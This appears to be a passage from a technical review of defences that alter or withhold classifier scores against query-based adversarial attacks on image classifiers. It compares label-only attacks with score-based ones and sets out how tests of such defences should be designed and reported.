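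The proof requires the defence to preserve the label of every picture an attacker might send, not only of ordinary test pictures. Dashed Line Defense and random scaling do this by construction, and Gradient Confusion does it through its final correction. Adversarial Attack on Attackers finds its logits by approximate optimisation, so the match is very close but may not be perfect. Chen and colleagues say their defence doesn't apply to decision-based attacks because it hardly affects the boundary. Fu and colleagues say the same of Dashed Line Defense.

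Because an attacker can always ignore the scores, the best label-only attack sets a limit for all these defences. For any goal,

queries needed with altered scores ≤ queries needed by the best label-only attack

Changing the scores while preserving the labels can, at most, make an attacker need as many queries as a label-only attack, and an operator who returns no scores reaches this limit immediately. If an attack takes 50 queries with true scores and 5,000 with labels, such a change can increase the number of queries at most a hundredfold. If the label-only attack takes 500, the maximum increase is tenfold.

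### Thousands of queries or hundreds

The defenders accept the limit but argue that it is high enough. In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues repeated Chen and colleagues' estimate that an attack takes dozens of queries with scores and thousands without them.

Chen and colleagues supported the claim by testing RamBo, a label-only attack, on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. The table compares this result with that of Square Attack on the defended network, with 2,500 queries for each attack. Since the defence changes almost no labels, RamBo should do about as well against the defended network.

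| Maximum Euclidean distortion | Accuracy under RamBo, undefended | Accuracy under Square Attack, linear score reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 90.01% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 63.46% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that RamBo achieved almost nothing at small distortions. At a distortion of 2.5, however, it left the network with 10% accuracy, so an attacker who ignored the scores would have done far better than one who trusted them. RamBo was also a weak choice for small distortions, as HopSkipJump had reached a median distortion of 0.56 on another CIFAR-10 classifier after 1,000 queries.

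The comparison looks worse for the defenders when the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel value, as in most of their experiments. *RayS* (2020), which introduced the RayS attack, reports a success rate of 99.8% on a small CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 0.031, about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Successful attacks took a median of 343.5 queries.

The ImageNet results are almost directly comparable with those for random scaling, because both studies attacked a pretrained ResNet-50 using 1,000 pictures, a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

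| Attack | Feedback | Success rate | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | True scores | 100% | 74 |
| Square Attack | Randomly scaled, 0.5 to 1,000 | 48.5% | 14 |
| NES | Randomly scaled, 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 2,651 |
| RayS | Label only | 99.8% | 574 |

Random scaling appears to protect about half the pictures, but only from attackers who keep using the scores. An attacker who switches to RayS, which doesn't use scores, succeeds on nearly all of them. The defence then raises the average number of queries from 74 to 574, a factor of about eight.

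Dashed Line Defense used the same limit of 0.05 but only 2,500 queries. RayS's successful attacks took 574 queries on average, so at most 23% of them can have taken 2,500 or more. RayS must therefore have succeeded on at least 76% of pictures within that budget. The best tactic against Dashed Line Defense succeeded on 39% for WideResNet-50. The networks differ, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

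The same problem arises when altered scores are combined with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues added linear score reversal to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and raised its accuracy under Square Attack from 67.44% to 80.13%. On a different adversarially trained network, RayS reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0% with up to 40,000 queries. Square Attack with true scores reduced it to 52.7%, so an attacker who can make that many queries gains little from the scores.

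Label-only attacks have improved since RayS. ADBA keeps RayS's blocks of +1s and −1s but compares two directions at a time instead of measuring each distance exactly. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ADBA as substantially more efficient than RayS and presents an attack that improves on ADBA, particularly at small query budgets. The new attack derives its starting direction from the frequencies in the original picture, which takes no queries, and then flips signs in regions that follow the resulting pattern.

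The reply still partly holds for attacks that keep the Euclidean distortion very small, and for targeted attacks, where the label-only methods often need thousands of queries. Dashtbani and colleagues add that extra queries make an attack easier to detect, and Lee and colleagues note that label-only attacks can require tens of thousands of very similar queries. The defense would then depend partly on history-based detection, which isn't certain to succeed. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

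### What honest users lose

Withholding the scores gives at least as much protection as altering them, so altering them is justified only if honest users get something useful in return. Adversarial Attack on Attackers meets this condition by the usual measure, calibration error, which it reduced from 3.52% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.42% to 4.30% on an ImageNet network. But the improvement comes from the second term in its optimisation, and an operator could recalibrate the scores without adding the misleading margins.

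An average can also hide large errors on individual pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture with a true logit margin of 1 has a top score of at most 73%. Linear score reversal returns a margin of 5 for it, which with ten classes implies a top score of at least 94%. Conversely, a picture with a true margin of 5 has a top score of at least 94%, but its returned top score is at most 73% if the defence reaches its target. Someone who used the returned scores to send the least certain pictures to a human reviewer would pick the wrong ones. The average can still improve, probably because most test pictures are much further from the boundary.

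Dashed Line Defense can give two nearly identical pictures very different scores. If only two classes matter, true logit margins of 5.00 and 4.90 both mean about 99% confidence, but the defense returns margins of 0.30 and 5.23, which mean 57% and 99%. Fu and colleagues point out that the change never exceeds τ. However, a change of 6 in the logit margin multiplies or divides the ratio between the top two scores by about 400. They recommend a larger τ where exact scores matter less.

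Dashtbani and colleagues measured calibration error on CIFAR-10 and found 2.7% without a defence, 2.2% with sine score reversal, 4.0% with scaling between 0.5 and 10, and 4.5% with scaling up to 1,000. They warn against using their method without further calibration in fields such as medicine, where people rely on confidence scores. Gradient Confusion changed the scores more than any of the four defences that Javeri and colleagues compared it with. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, its changes to all classes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for sine score reversal and 0.33 for random scaling. This exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because the system rescales the scores and corrects the label after applying the limit.

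Returning only the label gives users no warning when an answer is uncertain, but it gives them no false warnings either. Cloud vision services and biometric systems often do this already, according to Xu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues cite privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices as reasons.

Rounding is a compromise between returning exact scores and returning none. If a system rounds to two decimal places, no score is off by more than 0.005, far less than with any of the four defences. An attacker gets no guidance while the top score stays above 99.5%, which corresponds to a logit margin of about 5.3 when two classes dominate. Below that, changes smaller than the rounding step often disappear, and the attacker has to take larger steps or keep moving without guidance until the displayed score changes. But rounding never makes a falling score appear to rise, so the direction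 of every visible change is correct. Coarser rounding hides more information. With one decimal place and ten classes, the top score can take only ten values and provides at most 3.3 bits per query, compared with at most one bit from learning whether the original label has changed. An attacker should therefore need more queries than with full scores but fewer than with labels alone.

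## How tests of these defences changed, 2018 to 2026

Several of these defences looked strong in their first tests and much weaker in later ones, usually because a later study changed the attack but kept the same defence. A success rate describes one attack against one defence, so if the attack was not adapted to the defence, the rate depends partly on that mismatch.

### The principles of 2018 and 2020

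*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set out the rule that most later studies cite. The tester should build the attack after the designer has fully specified the defence, using everything known about it. Only the threat model (the stated assumptions about what the attacker can see and do) restricts the attack. If the designer then changes the defence, the tester needs a new attack.

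They also recommend running many attacks and counting the best result for each picture. Fu and colleagues instead report only the tactic that worked best overall. On WideResNet-50, Dashed Line Defense had accuracies of 72.3%, 64.8%, 60.9% and 71.9% against their four tactics, so they report 60.9%. If each tactic's failures were unrelated to the others', only about 21% of pictures would have survived all four. The true figure is probably well above that, because Zheng and colleagues found that every attack fails on some pictures, mostly those far from the boundary. Trying all four tactics would also take up to 10,000 queries per picture instead of 2,500.

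In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen recently published defences whose designers had already tried defence-aware attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that testers can't automate such attacks. But Fu and colleagues report that a tool from 2021 automates part of the work. They add that most research on defence-aware attacks assumes full access to the network and often neglects the number of queries. Defence-aware attacks without that access have received much less study.

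Adversarial Attack on Attackers shows why each revision of a defence needs a new test. Fu and colleagues report that its designers introduced the sine version after reviewers' comments exposed the linear version's weakness to attackers who reverse direction. Zheng and colleagues then ran unmodified attacks on the defence and called it "an ideal lightweight defense method". In 2026, Fu and colleagues alternated the search direction, and the sine version lost much of its apparent protection. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of 14,950 evaluations ran every attack in the same way to make the results comparable, which left little room to tailor an attack to one defence.

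### What an unmodified attack measures

The preprocessor experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues can be used to separate robustness from mismatch. With default settings and no knowledge of the preprocessor, HopSkipJump ended with about eight times its usual distortion when the classifier was behind each of three preprocessors. Ratios between the experimental results split each increase into three factors whose product is the total increase.

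| Preprocessor | Total increase | From untuned settings | From not knowing the preprocessor | Left against a tuned, aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 7.9 times | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 8.1 times | 5.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 8.1 times | 3.2 | 6.1 | 0.4 |

Only the last column shows the protection against an informed attacker. The three preprocessors look equally good in the first test, but two give almost no protection and the third makes the attack easier.

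Default attack settings favour the defence because developers usually choose them using undefended networks. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the defaults often worked well without a preprocessor but much less well with one. Better settings typically reduced the distortion by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by a factor of 15. Tuning can also change which attack looks strongest. Three attacks unaware of the preprocessor were tested against nearest-neighbour resizing. With default settings, Sign-OPT was the best, with a distortion of 24.8, compared with 28.5 for HopSkipJump and 45.4 for the Boundary Attack. After tuning, HopSkipJump reached 16.5 and the Boundary Attack 21.2, while Sign-OPT stayed at 24.8 and came last.

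Attacks that account for a defence also need tuning. Against JPEG compression at quality 100, HopSkipJump with the best settings reached a distortion of 3.5 without knowledge of the compression and 2.8 with it. With default settings, the figures were 5.7 and 28.9, so a tester who used only those settings would wrongly conclude that knowing about the defence harms the attacker.

A defence can also look stronger than it is when a defence-aware attack is poorly designed. In targeted attacks behind nearest-neighbour resizing, unaware HopSkipJump ended at a distortion of 153.4. A version based on Gao and colleagues' scaling-aware method reached 112.6, and one that avoids the resizing altogether reached 33.3, almost the same as without a preprocessor. Both of these versions are defence-aware, but a test using only the Gao-based one would have suggested that resizing more than triples the distortion.

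A similar problem affects Fu and colleagues' comparison of Dashed Line Defense with input noise. They designed their attack tactics to counter misleading scores, then ran the same tactics against noise of 0.02. The most successful tactic left 53.1% accuracy, and the standard attack left 53.3%. None of the tactics averages repeated answers, the usual way to counter noise, so an attack designed for noise could reduce accuracy further.

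### Reading success against queries

A graph of the success rate against the number of queries shows whether a defence delays an attack or stops it. The invented figures below illustrate this with an attack's success rates at a fixed distortion limit.

| Queries per picture | Undefended | Delaying defence | Blocking defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 60% | 30% |
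| 100,000 | 98% | 95% | 30% |

With the delaying defence, an attack needs ten times as many queries to reach any given success rate. With the blocking defence, the success rate levels off at 30%. The delaying defence would therefore look better in a study that stopped at 1,000 queries, but the blocking defence would look better if the study continued to 10,000.

The value of a delay depends on what queries cost and whether the operator can limit them. At $1.50 per thousand queries, an attack that needs 100,000 queries per picture instead of 10,000 costs the attacker $150 instead of $15. If the operator also limits each account to 1,000 queries a day, 100,000 queries take one account 100 days. Without a limit or a significant price, the delaying defence eventually protects only 5% of pictures. The blocking defence protects 70% even if queries are free, as long as no better attack exists.

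The comparison changes if the attacker doesn't care which picture gets through, because they can give up on each one after 100 queries and try another. Against the blocking defence, one success then takes at most 100/0.08 = 1,250 queries on average, hardly more than the 1,000 needed without a defence. The delaying defence raises the number to 10,000. An operator who wants to keep out all prohibited pictures might therefore prefer the delaying defence, while someone protecting one particular picture would prefer the blocking defence.

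Zheng and colleagues found that random input noise mainly increased the number of queries in targeted label-only attacks on ImageNet classifiers and reduced the success rate only slightly. Adversarial training left the number of queries about the same but lowered the success rate significantly.

A curve that levels off may only mean that the attack has stopped making progress, as QEBA did when it did not account for a resizing step. The curve's level is evidence about the defence only if a defence-aware attack levels off at the same point.

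### Budgets that are too small and tests that are too easy

When a test allows few queries, a defence that only delays an attack can appear to prevent it. Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks but 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks failed to produce even one adversarial example within 10,000. In the targeted setting that Suya and colleagues discuss, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time at 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to full scores succeeded almost every time. At that limit, a defence can lower the label-only attack's success rate by at most 20 percentage points, and a modest delay could produce most of that reduction.

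Different query budgets may also partly explain why the studies disagree about input noise. Byun and colleagues saw large drops in attack success with 10,000 or 20,000 queries, while Zheng and colleagues saw small drops with up to 100,000. The two studies also used different attacks and goals, so the budget may not be the only cause.

Suya and colleagues recommend running an attack until its success rate stops rising. Their evidence comes from attacks on substitute networks, which researchers usually stop after 10 steps, or 40 for targeted attacks. Running one such attack for longer raised its success rate from below 20% to nearly 80%. When they compared attacks by running time instead of steps, the order of two attacks reversed because one was nearly twice as fast per step. For an attacker who pays for queries, the corresponding measure is the total cost, including queries for tuning and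 for identifying the defence.

The opposite mistake is to choose a test in which every attack succeeds. If two attacks both succeed nearly 100% of the time, the test can't show which is stronger, and only the stronger one may work against a defence. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks and attacks on adversarially trained networks.

### Accuracy when the answers are random

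Accuracy under attack is easy to interpret when a classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that when the answers are random, accuracy curves differ between defences even at zero distortion.

The measure can overstate or understate the attacker's success. It counts mistakes caused by the noise alone as successes, and it counts a picture exactly on the boundary as a failure about half the time.

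Testers can reduce the problem by submitting each original and each altered picture many times and reporting how often the label is wrong. The definition of success then depends on the application. If the system mislabels an altered picture 30% of the time, a single upload usually fails, but there is an 83% chance that at least one of five uploads gets through. A system that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies would nearly always label the same picture correctly.

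### Results for one attacker applied to another

Tests with score-based attacks can't show how well a defence works against label-only attacks. This is clearest for defences that change scores but not labels, which have no effect on label-only attacks. The paper on such a defence may still describe it as protection against "query-based" or "black-box" attacks, terms that include both types. Zheng and colleagues avoid confusing the two by leaving Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a defence of this kind, out of their label-only comparison.

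Even among label-only attacks, the choice of attack can decide the result. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of defended ImageNet classifiers, Sign-OPT often failed on every image, QEBA and two related attacks succeeded on around 40%, and RayS and the Sign Flip Attack succeeded on more than 70% against every defence. A designer who tested only with Sign-OPT could have reported near-perfect protection.

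Attackers also differ in what they have besides the system's answers. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can send queries, what the system returns, and how much relevant data the attacker has and how closely it matches the training data. Their experiment on score-based attacks shows that an unequal comparison can mislead. ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute networks, needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which uses none. They then gave Square Attack the same networks. They first tried pictures that fooled those networks, and ran Square Attack only where this failed. The average fell to 117. A defence tested only against attackers without substitute networks may likewise look stronger than it is.

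### What a report should contain

A reader needs at least the following to judge a defence:

- **Ordinary accuracy:** the share of unattacked pictures that the system labels correctly with and without the defence. Tests that start only from correctly classified pictures don't give this figure.
- **Distortion:** the limit, how the study measures it, and the picture size at which it applies.
- **Success at several budgets:** for example at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, with the undefended system tested in the same way and failed attacks included.
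- **A label-only attack:** this applies to score-altering defences too. If the defence preserves every label, the designer can run the attack on the undefended system and get the same result.
- **A defence-aware attack:** one with settings tuned for the defence, and with the queries used for tuning included in the cost.

About 1,000 pictures are enough for most comparisons. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with one picture per class, and the results varied little between sets. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 pictures and 5 points for 100.

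Fu and colleagues tested Dashed Line Defense and reported accuracy on attacked and unattacked pictures. They also used two measures of distortion and plotted attack success as the attack proceeded. But they tested no label-only attack, and none of the attacks they ran used the defence's formula.

### Whether attackers know the defence

Some designers, including Chen and colleagues, object that real attackers don't know which defence a system uses. This is a reasonable assumption for a threat model, but how much an attacker's ignorance protects the system depends on how hard the defence is to identify.

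Sitawarin and colleagues needed at most 632 queries on average to identify a common preprocessor. For an attacker who alters 100 pictures on the same system, that adds about six queries per picture. With nearest-neighbour resizing, identifying the preprocessor lets the attacker avoid a fourfold increase in distortion.

Random answers are even easier to detect, because an attacker can send a picture near the boundary several times and see whether the label changes. An attacker using PopSkipJump also doesn't need to know in advance how strong the noise is.

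An attacker can detect score-altering defences from the scores they return at the decision boundary. The true margin there is close to zero, but with the standard settings, linear score reversal returns a logit margin of nearly 6 and Dashed Line Defense returns about 1.8. The attacker can find a boundary point with a binary search that uses only labels, which takes about 26 queries on an ImageNet photograph, and then check the scores. For Dashed Line Defense, 1.8 is also the product of its two secret settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, so the attacker then needs to find only one of them. The sine version returns the correct margin of zero exactly at the boundary, but a few more queries along the same line would show the margin rising and falling.

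Secrecy should protect a defence better when the transformation is unusual, or when the secret is a random key with many possible values, as in Gmail's file classifier. A designer who relies on such a key can still follow the 2018 rule by testing the defence against an attacker who knows everything except the key.

The effort of writing a special attack may also discourage attackers. Suya and colleagues cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who analysed real incidents and found that attackers prefer cheap, effective methods that are easy to automate. This supports the designers' argument if every attacker has to develop the method alone. But Sitawarin and colleagues have published the code for their preprocessor attacks, and Fu and colleagues have published theirs for attacks on altered scores. Later attackers can reuse that code, so they mainly have to make the queries.
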